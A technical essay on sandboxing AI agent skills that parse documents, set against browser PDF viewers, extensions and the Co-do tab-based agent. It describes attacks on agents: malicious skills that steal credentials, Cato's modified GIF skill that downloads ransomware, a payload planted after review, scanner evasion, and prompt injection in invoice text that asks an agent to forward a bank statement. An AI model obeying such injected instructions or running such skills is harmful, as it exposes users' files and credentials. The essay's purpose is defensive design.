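# Least-privilege sandboxing for AI agent skills that parse documents

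## What a document-parsing skill can reach

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it take actions such as opening files, running commands, and contacting online services. This program, called the harness, decides which of the model's requested actions to allow and runs them. People extend agents by installing skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions and, optionally, scripts and data, which the agent loads when a task calls for it. For example, a skill might hold a company's report template or a procedure for filling in PDF forms.

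Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard two months later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts several dozen agent products that now support it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex. Community marketplaces offer hundreds of thousands of skills, and the large marketplaces require no security review before publication.

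A sandbox is an execution environment that blocks a program from using files, network addresses or system functions it hasn't been granted. Browsers run web pages in sandboxes, but a skill on a personal computer often runs with all of the agent's access, even if its only job is to read a PDF. Document parsing is a good case for examining whether skills need that access, because a parser only has to read some files and save the result.

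### From folder to running script

The only file a skill must have is SKILL.md. It opens with a short header that gives the skill's name and description. The author can write anything in the prose below the header. Any scripts, reference documents and templates go in the same folder.

Two optional fields in a skill's header concern access, but neither restricts it much. In the open standard, Agent Skills' *Specification*, the `compatibility` field is free text where an author can mention, for instance, that the skill needs the internet. The `allowed-tools` field, still experimental, lists tools that are "pre-approved to run". The agent can use these tools without asking the user, but a skill that lists only a file-reading tool does not lose access to the others. Products also treat the list differently. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for the user's own computer, applies it when authorizing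 tools, while Li and colleagues report that Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents ignores it. The standard has no field for the files a skill will read or the addresses it will contact.

Agents load a skill in stages to save space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. At startup, the harness gives the model the name and description of every installed skill, which take up about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. When a request matches a description, the model reads the body of SKILL.md. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* gives the example of a user asking Claude to extract and summarize the text of a PDF. Claude prints the PDF skill's SKILL.md using bash, a shell program that takes typed commands and can start any other program. Because the task involves no forms, Claude leaves the skill's form-filling guide unread and follows the remaining instructions.

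Claude runs scripts through the same shell and receives only their output, so the code never enters the context window. This saves tokens and makes results repeatable, but it also means that Claude normally acts on a result without having seen the code that produced it.

### Whose access the script uses

When a harness starts a script on someone's laptop, the operating system treats it like any other program that person runs. The script can open any file the user's account can open and connect wherever the account can connect. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning access a program has because of whose session it runs in, without anyone specifically granting it. Anthropic writes that skills in Claude Code have the same network access as any other program on the computer.

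A skill that can read a user's files can often read the user's credentials too. Programs keep keys and login tokens in predictable places on disk or in environment variables, which are named values that a program inherits from whatever started it. Ordinary file permissions do little to protect them from a skill. On Linux, for example, Anthropic says Claude Code stores API keys and tokens in a file that only the owner's account may read. This keeps out other people on the machine, but a script started by the owner's agent can still read the file because it runs under the owner's account.

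Permission prompts reduce the risk somewhat. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a command that matches no existing rule needs the user's approval by default. But the user is approving only the start of a program, and the command looks the same whether the parser is legitimate or malicious.

Some earlier agent extensions worked differently. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a tool, which is a single operation with a fixed interface, from a skill, which is a reusable procedure that may call many tools. ChatGPT plugins and Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers both offer tools. A plugin came with a manifest, a machine-readable file that declares what an extension needs or offers. Li and colleagues compare skills, plugins and MCP servers along nine dimensions, two of which matter most for confinement.

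| Mechanism | Where its code runs | Whether its declaration binds |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins (2023–2024) | On the plugin provider's servers | Yes: the model can call only the operations in the manifest |
| MCP servers (2024) | On a remote server, or on the user's machine as a local process | Partly: the declaration limits what an agent may request, but not which files or addresses the server itself uses |
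| Skills (2025) | In a managed environment or on the user's machine, depending on the product | No: the standard requires only a name and a description, and defines no enforcement for the optional tool list |

The plugins in the table had drawbacks too. A manifest limited what the model could request, but not what the provider did with the data its server received. Plugins also required programming skill and could not express a procedure of several steps. Few people used them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Skills succeeded because they allow more freedom, which also makes them hard to confine.

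Li and colleagues argue that even where a product sandboxes a skill, neither the user nor an auditing program can tell whether the sandbox is tight enough, because the skill never had to declare what it needs. That seems right for a sprawling skill, but the user can often infer the needs of a narrow one from the task.

### An invoice skill and its surplus access

Suppose a bookkeeper installs a skill that turns supplier invoices into a spreadsheet. Its script opens each PDF in a folder called `invoices`, finds the supplier, date, invoice number and total, and writes one row per invoice to `totals.xlsx`. The script needs read access to that folder, write access to that file, and its own code with a PDF library. It doesn't need network access or a shell, although the loading procedure described above uses a shell to start it. A harness that withholds the shell from the skill must therefore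 launch the script some other way.

On the bookkeeper's laptop, with no sandbox, the same script could also reach:

- every other document in the account, such as payroll files and bank statements
- passwords stored by the browser, and the SSH keys that log the bookkeeper in to other machines
- cloud and API tokens, on disk or in environment variables
- any address on the internet, and the other machines on the office network
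- any program on the laptop, including the shell
- the files that steer the agent itself

Many agents read standing instructions at startup from files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Li and colleagues point out that a skill with write access to these files can change how the agent behaves in later sessions, and that deleting the skill does not undo the change.

Least privilege is the principle that a program gets only the access its task needs. This script needs to read one folder and write one file. A harness could enforce this with rules about paths, or it could give the script capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. A path such as `invoices/march.pdf` is not a capability, because any program can write it down and the operating system decides access by checking what the account may do. An open file handle is closer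 to one, because a program that holds it can read the file and no program can get one by guessing. So the harness could open the invoices and the spreadsheet itself and pass the script only the handles. This works only if the harness also removes the script's ordinary power to open files by name, since the script would otherwise keep its ambient authority.

Capabilities also help against the confused deputy problem, in which somebody tricks a program into using its legitimate access on their behalf. Suppose the script runs with the bookkeeper's rights and names its output file after the invoice number. The supplier who typed that number then has some control over where the script writes. If the script instead holds a handle to one spreadsheet and cannot open anything else, the supplier cannot redirect its output to another file.

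Li and colleagues recommend running bundled scripts in isolation, but they judge strict isolation incompatible with skills that need broad file access, such as document processing that reads and writes arbitrary project files. The sample PDF skill in their paper is allowed to read any PDF in the current folder, and it tells the agent to download PDFs that are on the web. The skill's script needs neither power if the user picks the files, the harness downloads any that are on the web, and the parser receives the results. Skills differ in how much of their broad access the task requires and how much comes from the way the author wrote them, so each has to be assessed separately, and nearly all of the invoice skill's broad access is unnecessary for its task.

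### Three threats that need different defences

The most obvious danger is a skill written by an attacker, in which the PDF parsing is either a cover or a real service with malicious behavior added. In early 2026, analysts attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills on the ClawHub marketplace to twelve publisher accounts, in a campaign named ClawHavoc. The skills stole API keys, SSH keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. ClawHub then began scanning uploads, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace from February to May 2026 and still found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked. Two installed password-stealing software on Macs, and another evaded the scanners by inflating its file size beyond their limits.

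Scanners also cannot detect a payload that is added after they run, which is a more serious weakness of inspection than file size. In June 2026 researchers at Air Security published a skill whose own files contained nothing harmful. It told the agent to consult a documentation page that the researchers controlled, and they put the payload there after the skill had passed review. Li and colleagues report that the skill gave Air Security control of more than 26,000 agents and that every scanner had cleared it.

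A malicious file can be dangerous even when the skill is benign. PDF is a complicated format, and programs that parse it have bugs. If one of those bugs corrupts the parser's memory, a carefully built file may be able to take over the running process. Checking the skill's author or reading its code for bad intentions doesn't prevent this, because the attacker is whoever sent the file. At the operating-system level, the outcome is the same as with a malicious skill, because hostile code is running inside the script's process with the script's access. A sandbox designed to contain hostile code therefore covers both cases.

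Sandboxing the parsing script does not prevent prompt injection, in which the model follows text in a document or other input as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, an invoice might include a sentence in which the supplier asks the agent to forward last month's bank statement. A correctly working parser extracts that sentence and returns it to the model along with the totals, without running any hostile code. If the model obeys, it uses the agent's own tools, which sit outside any sandbox around the script, and the agent becomes a confused deputy. What the agent may do with the parser's output therefore has to be restricted separately. The risk is smaller if the script fills in the spreadsheet and returns only the number of invoices processed, but it comes back as soon as the agent reads the spreadsheet.

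Observation is no substitute for either. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* summarizes a white paper by Noma Security. Noma's researchers note that defenders can log what goes into and comes out of an MCP call, but tracing an agent's action back to one line of a skill is largely guesswork. They recommend limiting what the agent can do at the point of execution. Noma sells agent security and so has an interest in that advice, but the reasoning holds up regardless.

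### The GIF skill that ran ransomware

On 2 December 2025 Cato CTRL, the threat-research team of the security firm Cato Networks, published a demonstration of a malicious skill, *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare* (Cherny, 2025). The team took Anthropic's open-source GIF Creator, a skill that makes animated images from the user's material, and added one small function. The function looked like a routine finishing step for the image, but it downloaded and ran a second script. That script brought in MedusaLocker, a real ransomware program, which encrypted the files on the test machine. The user had approved the skill once and saw no further prompt or warning.

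Researchers ran this demonstration in a controlled environment, and it harmed nobody. It didn't take much expertise. According to Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025), Cherny asked Claude Code where in the skill to put the change.

Accounts differ on why the model missed it. Li and colleagues blame the loading design, which keeps the script's code out of the context window and so gave the agent no basis for judging it. But Cherny writes that Claude did display and approve the main script, and Axios also reports that Claude reviewed the visible code. It could not review the code that the script fetched afterwards. Cherny's account is first-hand, and it is more worrying because it suggests that having the model read every bundled script would not have been enough. A wary reviewer might still have objected to an image tool that downloads and runs code, but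 Claude did not.

The attack needed to download from the network, start a program, and write to any file. An image tool that works on user-supplied material should need no network access, no ability to start programs, and permission to write only its own output. Removing any one of the three kinds of access would have stopped this attack, but some restrictions protect better than others. If the network is blocked, an attacker can still put the payload in the skill's folder, where it may go unnoticed. If the skill can't start programs, the downloaded file can't launch, but a scripting language can usually run new code inside the existing process. Restricting writes gives stronger protection because code that can write to only one file can damage only that file.

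That limit does not prevent theft, however, because an attacker steals files by reading them and sending them out. Anthropic therefore advises restricting both file and network access. A compromised agent can send out SSH keys if its network access is unrestricted, and unrestricted file access lets it tamper with the system until it regains the network.

Cato had reported the issue to Anthropic on 30 October. Anthropic replied that skills are designed to execute code, that Claude warns users before it runs one, and that "it is the user's responsibility to only use and execute trusted Skills". Cherny accepts that skills run code by design, but objects that a user who approves a GIF tool thereby also approves downloads, new programs and outgoing connections. She calls this mismatch a consent gap. Anthropic's advice is sensible, but trusting a skill's author protects only against malicious skills.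 The bookkeeper can have good reason to trust the invoice skill and still open a hostile invoice with it.

The result would have depended on where the skill ran. Through the Claude API, Anthropic's service for developers, skills run in an isolated container on Anthropic's side, without network access, and cannot install packages during the run. Cherny's modified skill could not have downloaded anything there, and ransomware could have reached only the files inside the container. On claude.ai, the consumer product, skills may have full, partial or no network access, depending on the settings. In Claude Code, a skill has the user's own network access unless the user turns on isolation. The skill folder is the same in all three products, so a claim that a skill is safe means little unless it names the product.

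Even the API container doesn't fully enforce least privilege. A developer can load up to 20 skills for one request, as Anthropic's *Using Agent Skills with the API* explains, and the service copies all of them into the same container, where Claude runs their scripts through a shell. In this container, the invoice skill would lose network access, which it never needed, but it would still have a shell and share the container with any other skills loaded for the request.

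## How browsers confine PDF viewers and extensions

A web browser runs other people's code on almost every page it opens. Users seldom know who wrote that code and don't read it first, so browser makers have to assume that some of it is hostile. In *the browser is the sandbox*, Simon Willison quotes Paul Kinlan, a developer advocate at Google, who describes the browser as a sandbox developed over thirty years to run untrusted code. Kinlan applied the idea to agents by building Co-do, an agent file manager that runs in a browser tab.

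Barth, Jackson and Reis described the original design of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome. They wrote that most browsers of the time put the user and the web in a single protection domain, so an attacker who exploited a serious bug could steal the user's files or install malware. A skill that runs unsandboxed on a laptop today carries much the same risk.

### How a page runs without the user's access

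The basic rule of the web is the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of a scheme (such as https), a host name and a port number. A script from one origin may not read the documents or stored data of another, which is why a user can keep a bank's site open in one tab and an unknown site in the next. The policy restricts sending much less. Pages routinely load images and scripts from other origins, and each load sends a request to the other origin's server. A web page therefore has network access through the browser, whereas the invoice skill could manage with less.

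The browser's code enforces the same-origin policy, and that code has bugs. Chromium therefore adds a boundary that the operating system enforces. It splits the browser into one privileged browser process and multiple renderer processes, which interpret pages and run their scripts. (A process is a running program with its own memory.) Chromium's *Sandbox* explains how this works on Windows, where the browser process acts as the broker, a trusted program that performs narrow operations for sandboxed processes.

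A renderer must make a system call, which is a request to the operating system, to access the disk or the screen. Windows checks most of these requests against the process's access token, which lists its rights. The browser process starts each renderer with a token that grants almost no rights, so the checks fail. Other Windows settings stop sandboxed code from starting programs, reading the clipboard or opening network connections.

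The browser process opens almost everything a renderer uses and passes it the handles, which is close to the capability arrangement that would suit the invoice script. The browser process can also carry out particular operations for a sandboxed program, under rules that it sets before the program starts and that nothing can change while the program runs. For example, a rule might allow read-only access to files whose names match a pattern.

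Chromium's engineers assume that sandboxed code is malicious from shortly after it starts. For a document parser, that assumption applies whether the parser's author is dishonest or a file it opens is hostile. But sandboxed code can still escape through a bug in Windows. It can also access files on drives that use FAT, an older file system without access rights, if it can guess their paths. Chromium also doesn't use the sandbox to limit a renderer's processor time or memory.

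At first, this design protected the computer from the web but did little to protect websites from one another. Pages from several sites could share a renderer, and an attacker who took it over could read whatever those pages had put in its memory. The Spectre attacks, which exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time, made the problem worse by letting a script read other data in its process without exploiting a browser bug.

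*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Chrome locks each renderer to one site. The browser process checks requests for cookies, saved passwords and similar data against that lock. An attacker who has taken over a renderer can make it send a false site identity, but the browser process keeps its own record. A site is defined by its scheme and registered domain, so it may include several origins. A company's shop and its help pages, for example, may have different origins and still share a process. Reis and colleagues chose sites over origins for compatibility, because up to 13.4 percent of page loads changed their origin while running.

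Chromium's developers turned on site isolation for all sites on desktop computers in version 67. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, Chrome for Android isolates only some sites, mainly those where users log in, and only on devices with about 2 GB of memory or more. Chrome for iOS has no site isolation, because it uses Apple's WebKit engine, which doesn't support it.

### What separate processes cost

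Reis and colleagues measured the overhead of Site Isolation during two weeks of October 2018 by comparing equal groups of Chrome users on Windows with and without it. With Site Isolation, the median number of renderer processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2, and the 99th percentile, which represents people with very many sites open, rose from 35.0 to 52.7. Each process did less work, so the median renderer's private memory fell from 87.2 MB to 42.3 MB, and total memory use rose by only 9 to 13 percent. The time until a page first showed content increased by at most 2.25 percent.

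Tests of single pages gave worse results. One gaming site needed ten renderer processes and used 89 percent more memory than before. The increase is smaller for ordinary users because they have several tabs open, and Chrome can often put a new frame into an existing process for the same site.

These figures don't predict the overhead of isolating an agent's skills, since Chrome was already running several sandboxed processes before the change. But a parsing script that runs for a few seconds and exits is an easier case than dozens of tabs that stay open all day. The engineering is also easier, because an invoice parser doesn't have to share a page or exchange messages with other isolated content. Site Isolation took almost 450,000 lines of code, and the most disruptive part was supporting frames from different sites within one page, which have to be drawn together and exchange messages.

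The security benefit is harder to measure. In the six months before Site Isolation launched, Chrome's developers received nine reports of bugs that bypassed the same-origin policy. In the six months after, they received two, and Site Isolation blocked both. These counts are small, but they are consistent with the team's analysis of older bugs, which found 94 flaws between 2014 and 2018 that let an attacker read another origin's documents. Process separation is designed to contain this kind of flaw.

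### A hostile invoice in Chrome and in Firefox

Suppose the bookkeeper opens a supplier's invoice in Chrome instead of giving it to the skill. The browser obtains the file, and PDFium, an open-source library, parses it and draws the pages. PDFium is written in C++, where programming mistakes can corrupt memory, so a hostile invoice may be able to exploit it. Chromium's developers address this risk with a rule that all the code in the browser's PDF folder "should run in sandboxed child processes".

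If the invoice exploits PDFium, the attacker's code runs in a process that cannot open the payroll files or start a program. To do either, the attacker needs another flaw, in the browser process or in the operating system. On the bookkeeper's laptop, the skill's script might read the same file with a library that has the same kind of bug, and that bug alone would let the attacker do both.

Chrome also isolates the PDF viewer from the page around it, since many sites embed PDFs in their own pages. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* lists the isolation of PDF plugins among the techniques that stop a hijacked page from reading frames that belong to other sites. An agent needs this kind of isolation to protect confidential documents, such as contracts, as well as a sandbox to protect the computer from malicious ones.

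Firefox's built-in PDF viewer, PDF.js, is written in JavaScript and runs on the same engine as a web page's scripts. JavaScript programs don't manage memory directly, so a bug in the viewer's own code doesn't normally corrupt memory as a bug in C++ code can. A malicious file might still cause the viewer to run a script, but that script would have only the viewer's access, not the user's. To gain the user's access, an attacker would have to exploit a flaw in the JavaScript engine and then escape Firefox's process sandbox.

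Firefox's process sandbox resembles Chrome's. Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox/Process model* describes a parent process that has ordinary access to files, devices and the network and acts as a broker for the other processes. The parent should run only trusted code, so untrusted web content belongs in child processes.

Both browsers run a PDF parser without giving it access to everything the user's account can reach, and millions of people use them without having to think about it. The harness's task is somewhat harder because the invoice script has to save its results, while a viewer only has to display a document. Giving the script write access to a single file is enough to meet that need.

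### Extensions with far more access than they needed

A browser's PDF viewer comes from the browser's maker, but anyone can write an extension. Users install extensions from a marketplace to add functions such as ad blocking or word lookup. Extensions are the closest precedent for skills in both respects, and their early history is also similar.

*Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth, Saxena and colleagues, 2010) examined 25 popular Firefox extensions. Firefox extensions then ran with the user's full privileges, so they could read and write any file and launch other programs. The study found that 22 of the 25 (88 percent) needed less than this, and that 76 percent used interfaces more powerful than their work required, which made it difficult to reduce their privileges.

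The 76 percent figure suggests that permissions are hard to add to an existing system. If extensions can store preferences only through an interface that can also write to any file, a browser cannot allow the first without allowing the second. The shell creates the same problem for agents. A skill that uses the shell only to unpack an archive can still start any program, and the harness cannot easily tell how much of that access the skill needs. Somebody has to supply a separate operation for unpacking archives before the harness can remove the skill's shell access.

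Barth and colleagues proposed an extension system, later adopted by Chrome, that divides an extension into two kinds of component. Content scripts run inside web pages, where they are most exposed to attack, and have few privileges of their own. The core extension holds the permissions and doesn't interact with pages directly, but exchanges messages with the content scripts.

An extension's developer lists its permissions in a manifest that ships with the extension. An extension that hasn't declared access to bookmarks can't read them, and an attacker who takes over an extension can't request anything new. Chrome also runs content scripts in "isolated worlds". A content script can read and change the page, but the page's own scripts can't reach the content script's variables or functions.

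### How well the permissions worked

Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, tested this design on the 50 most popular extensions and 50 picked at random. They watched each extension's network traffic, read its source code, and built working attacks to confirm what they found. They looked for mistakes by honest developers and excluded malicious extensions, so their results apply mainly to the hostile invoice and only indirectly to the hostile skill.

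They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of the extensions. Popularity was no protection, as 22 of the affected extensions came from the popular half. In 27 extensions an attacker could take over the core. Without a permission system, each of those 27 would have handed over all of the browser's privileges. With permissions, the damage varied a great deal:

| Worst outcome of a takeover | Extensions (of 27) |
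|---|---|
| Access to the content of all websites | 12 |
| Private data such as browsing history, or access to particular sensitive sites | 8 |
| Access to sites without sensitive data, or a power to annoy the user | 3 |
| No permissions gained | 4 |

Permissions made a substantial difference in 15 cases but little in the other 12, where developers had requested access to every site. Carlini and colleagues concluded that permissions were worth having as a second line of defence but were not enough on their own. For skills, the equivalent of access to every site is access to every file in the project, and a harness that grants it loses most of the benefit of permissions.

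The isolated worlds worked very well, and only three extensions had flaws in their content scripts. The split between content scripts and core was less reliable, because developers undermined it. Carlini and colleagues examined 61 extensions whose content scripts appeared sound and found that in 23 of them, an attacker who did take over the content script could use some or all of the core's powers by sending it messages. For example, AdBlock's core would run any function that the content script named, including one that runs arbitrary code.

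Any broker can have this weakness. If the harness only lets the invoice script append rows to `totals.xlsx`, a hijacked script can write false rows and nothing worse. If the harness lets it write any text to any path, the broker becomes a confused deputy and the sandbox protects very little.

Carlini and colleagues also concluded that security should not be left to the developer's discretion. Thirty-one of the 100 extensions had a flaw that two simple habits would have prevented: using encrypted connections, and inserting outside text into a page as plain text instead of HTML, the markup language of web pages. The researchers therefore proposed compulsory rules. Banning both scripts fetched over unencrypted connections and scripts embedded in a page's HTML would have prevented 47 of the 50 vulnerabilities in extension cores. The ban on embedded scripts would have broken 79 of the 100 extensions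 as written, but their developers could have adapted all of them without major changes. Chrome soon began to impose some of these rules through Content Security Policy, a browser mechanism that restricts which scripts may run.

### Code and declarations after installation

The ban that Carlini and colleagues tested still let developers fetch scripts over secure connections. Manifest V3, the current version of Chrome's extension platform, bars remotely hosted code, with narrow exceptions. An extension may download data while it runs, but the scripts it executes must be in the package its developer submitted to the store, so reviewers can inspect the code that will run.

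A rule like Manifest V3's for skills would have prohibited Cato's modified GIF Creator, but not the skill from Air Security, whose payload was on a documentation page. The rule depends on distinguishing between fetching data and fetching code, which is hard to do for agents because they may follow as instructions a page that a browser would treat as data.

The rule has limits for extensions too. Someone who takes over a developer's account can put harmful code into the next version of the package, which will have the permissions users already granted. An extension with permission to read every site can also misuse what it reads without downloading any code.

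Even so, enforcement changes how developers behave. When a program can use only the access it has declared, declaring too little breaks it, so the usual mistake is to declare too much. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse among agent skills, based on a scan of 6,309 skills from two marketplaces in July and August 2026. Of the 6,061 skills whose headers could be parsed, only 770 declared any tools, and 59 percent of those declared less than their contents appeared able to do.

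Pandey and colleagues blame the lack of enforcement, since a skill works just as well when its declaration omits some of its abilities. The 59 percent is an estimate, because a language model inferred each skill's abilities from its files. Their explanation doesn't depend on the exact figure, though, and it suggests that declarations would be more accurate if the harness enforced them instead of only requesting them.

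Extensions also need protection from one another. *CrossFire* (Buyukkayhan, Onarlioglu and colleagues) showed that older Firefox extensions were not isolated, so a malicious extension could use the powers of a legitimate one. A Mozilla vice president acknowledged the problem and said that the newer extension interfaces were inherently more secure (quoted in Loeb 2016). Chromium now ensures that extensions don't share a process with each other or with web pages. In this respect, the Claude API's shared container is closer to the older Firefox than to Chromium.

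### What carries over to skills

Most of the browser's mechanisms have a workable counterpart for a skill that parses documents:

| Browser mechanism | Counterpart for the invoice skill |
|---|---|
| Page process without access to files, sockets or other programs | The harness runs the script in a sandbox with no network and no shell |
| Browser process that opens resources and passes on handles | The harness opens the chosen invoices and the spreadsheet for the script |
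| Separate processes for separate sites | A separate sandbox for each skill |
| Split between content scripts and core extension | A parser with no powers, and a broker that can only add rows to the spreadsheet |
| Permissions in an extension's manifest | A declaration of files and addresses that the harness enforces |
| Manifest V3's ban on remotely hosted code | The harness runs only the scripts that were in the folder at installation |
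| Same-origin policy | For stored files, separate storage for each skill; within the model's context, none |

Developers can also build what the first two rows describe with WebAssembly, a portable program format whose code can call only the outside functions its host supplies. Wassette uses WebAssembly for agent tools.

The comparison fails in the last row. A skill's scripts run in a process, which the operating system can confine. Its instructions enter the model's context alongside the user's request, the instructions of any other skill in use, and whatever text the parser returns. A harness can label each passage with its source, but the label is only more text in the model's input. Windows blocks a renderer from opening a file regardless of what the renderer's code does, but no similar mechanism separates the passages in a context window.

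Browser extensions had a milder form of this problem. Of the 50 core vulnerabilities that Carlini and colleagues found, 20 arose because an extension inserted outside data, such as the title of a web page, into its own page as HTML, and the browser ran any script in it. Browser makers could solve this because HTML has a syntax for scripts, so the browser can display the text and refuse to run the scripts. English has no such syntax for instructions, so a request to forward last month's bank statement consists of the same words whether the bookkeeper types it or a supplier prints it on an invoice.

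Separate sandboxes for scripts don't help here. Pandey and colleagues point out that installing a skill gives its instructions authority over the agent. A malicious skill with no scripts could therefore instruct the agent to read the invoice skill's spreadsheet and post it somewhere.

The nearest equivalent to site isolation would be a separate model session for each skill, with its own context and only the tools that the skill needs. A session for the invoice skill would have no access to the bookkeeper's other documents. But its answer would still enter the main session as text, which could contain a hostile instruction unless the harness accepted only answers too simple to contain one, such as a single number.

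## Co-do: an agent file manager inside a browser tab

Paul Kinlan built Co-do in January 2026 to find out whether a browser could host something like Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. At the time, Cowork ran its code on the user's desktop in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Co-do is a web page where the user selects a folder, chooses a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and enters an API key for that company's service. The model can then list, read, edit and move the files in the folder.

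Kinlan's *Co-do* runs entirely in the browser, according to its documentation. The harness is JavaScript in the page, so the browser confines both the harness and the tools. An attacker who exploits a bug in the harness gains only the powers of one web page.

### The folder picker

A web page normally can't open files on the user's disk. The File System Access API, a set of browser functions, lets a page open files and folders that the user selects. When the user clicks "Select Folder", the browser opens its own folder picker, which a page can't open without some action by the user. Chrome blocks certain sensitive locations, including the folder that usually holds SSH keys. After the user picks a folder and agrees to let the page edit it, the page receives a handle to that folder.

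The handle works as a capability. The page uses it to look up files by name, and the browser rejects names such as `..` that would lead to the parent folder. The browser also checks permission at each new read or write, so if the user withdraws it, the next operation fails.

The browser distinguishes only between reading and writing. Co-do also lets the user decide, for each operation, whether the model may always perform it, must ask first, or may never perform it. But the page's own code enforces those settings, so a hostile script that took over the page could delete files even if the user had forbidden deletion. It still couldn't reach files outside the folder.

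### Where the page can send data

A Content Security Policy (CSP) can restrict a page's network requests as well as its scripts. The server sends the policy with the page, and the browser checks the address of each request against an allowlist before sending it. Co-do's policy allows requests only to the AI providers.

This matters even for requests that don't appear to send data. Suppose instructions in a malicious invoice cause the model to put an image in its answer, with a customer's bank details in the image's address. To display the image, the browser would have to request that address, which would send the details to whoever runs the server. A policy like Co-do's stops the browser from making that request. However, CSP doesn't stop a user from following a link, and a link's address can carry the same data.

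Co-do also displays the model's answers in sandboxed frames. A frame is a page inside another page, and HTML's `sandbox` attribute restricts what it can do. According to a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a sandboxed frame loses its origin unless the developer restores it. The same-origin policy then separates the frame from the surrounding page, and the frame can't use cookies or browser storage. This stops a script hidden in an answer from reading the API key, which Co-do's main page keeps in browser storage.

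Giving such a frame its own network policy is harder, because a policy usually comes from a server, while the frame's content may come straight from the model. Kinlan's solution, which Willison calls complex, puts one frame inside another so that network rules apply to the inner one. The inner frame inherits the outer frame's policy because it gets its content directly from the outer frame and has no address of its own.

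A simpler method is to write the policy at the top of the frame's own HTML. Willison (2026), in *Can JavaScript Escape a CSP Meta Tag Inside an Iframe?*, reports tests in Chromium and Firefox in which hostile scripts in the frame tried to remove the policy, change it, and replace the whole document. The policy stayed in force each time because the browser adopts it while reading the HTML.

The page surrounding a sandboxed frame must also be secure. In October 2026, Willison described a flaw, since fixed, that let content escape ChatGPT's sandboxed preview frames through messages that the surrounding page accepted.

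### Tools without a terminal

The third layer is for code that processes files. Co-do's custom tools are precompiled WebAssembly programs, and each runs in a Web Worker, a background thread of the page. Co-do gives them files through a virtual file system and blocks every attempt to open a network socket. The worker can't read or change the page, and the page's CSP applies to it too.

Co-do also adds limits that Chromium's own sandbox lacks. It stops tools that run too long and caps their memory at 32 MB by default and 256 MB at most.

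A worker is a thread that normally shares an operating-system process with its page, so Kinlan's documentation overstates the separation when it calls this arrangement process isolation. Only the browser's WebAssembly engine separates the tool from the page, because the operating system's sandbox protects only the computer outside. An attacker who broke the engine could reach the selected folder and the API key, but would need another flaw to reach anything else. The project also includes a fallback that runs tools on the page's main thread, where Co-do has no worker to terminate if a tool hangs.

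### The invoice skill in a tab

Co-do works with prompts and tools, so the bookkeeper would have to convert the invoice skill's instructions into a prompt and its script into a WebAssembly tool. The bookkeeper would also have to move `totals.xlsx` into the `invoices` folder or select a parent folder that holds both.

The model can find the PDFs with Co-do's `list_files` operation, but none of the 18 built-in operations extracts text from them. A developer could add text extraction by compiling an existing PDF library to WebAssembly. A Python script might instead run in Pyodide, a build of Python that runs in the browser, though Co-do would need changes to support it. In *OPFS + Pyodide test harness*, Willison (2026) used Pyodide to query databases in the browser's private file storage.

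Writing the result is awkward too, because an `.xlsx` file is a compressed archive of several smaller files, which the model can't produce by writing text. Either the tool must build the archive, or the bookkeeper must accept a plain-text table that Excel can import.

Suppose one of the invoices exploits a bug in the PDF library. The attacker's code runs inside the WebAssembly program and has access only to the files that Co-do passed to it. If it tries to open a socket, Co-do's runtime returns an error. If it finds a way to make a web request, the browser blocks the request under CSP. It can't start another program, because browsers give web pages no function for doing so.

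The attacker can still return false totals or text that misleads the model. If an invoice contains an instruction to forward last month's bank statement, the model can't follow it, because it has no email tool and can't read a statement outside the folder. But the model could overwrite or delete other invoices if the user's settings allow it.

The lack of a terminal is partly a design choice. *ShadowClaw*, another agent that runs in a browser tab, lists a Bash tool and runs a virtual machine in the page. Such a shell has no more access to the user's computer than the tab has. A shell on a laptop is dangerous because of what it can access, so a skill that only needs familiar text-processing commands could run them in a tab at much lower risk.

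Not having a shell makes even simple work harder. Willison's screenshot of Co-do shows him asking for the three most recently edited files in a folder. The model made 26 tool calls, then answered from a sample on the grounds that there were too many files to check. A single shell command would have sorted all of them by date, but Co-do would need a separate operation for this.

Kinlan seems to have reached a similar view. In a later post, *The Browser as a Sandbox*, he still considers the browser's security boundaries strong, but writes that "sandboxing is only half the battle" and that the rest is making the technology useful. He also says that many people he follows in the web industry oppose these changes or see no value in them.

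### What the design leaves open

Co-do needs a Chromium-based browser such as Chrome or Edge, because Safari supports the File System Access API only in part and Firefox doesn't offer the folder picker. An older feature, which Willison tested in Chrome, Firefox and Safari, lets a page read a whole folder but not change it. This may suit the invoice skill better, because the page could read the invoices and offer the finished spreadsheet as a download, but it couldn't damage the originals.

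Co-do's own method leaves everything in the selected folder at risk. It has no operation for restoring a file that the model has overwritten or deleted, so a cautious bookkeeper would work on a copy of the folder.

The browser's protection also ends when another program opens the output. A spreadsheet can contain formulas and links to outside data, and some formats can contain macros, which are small programs. If text from a malicious invoice ends up in a cell as a formula, Excel may evaluate it later with the bookkeeper's access. The tool should therefore write supplier names and invoice numbers as plain text, which the browser can't enforce.

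Many skills also depend on desktop programs, for example to convert Word files or read scanned pages. A web page can't start those programs, so each one needs a WebAssembly version or an online service. Co-do's network policy would block the service.

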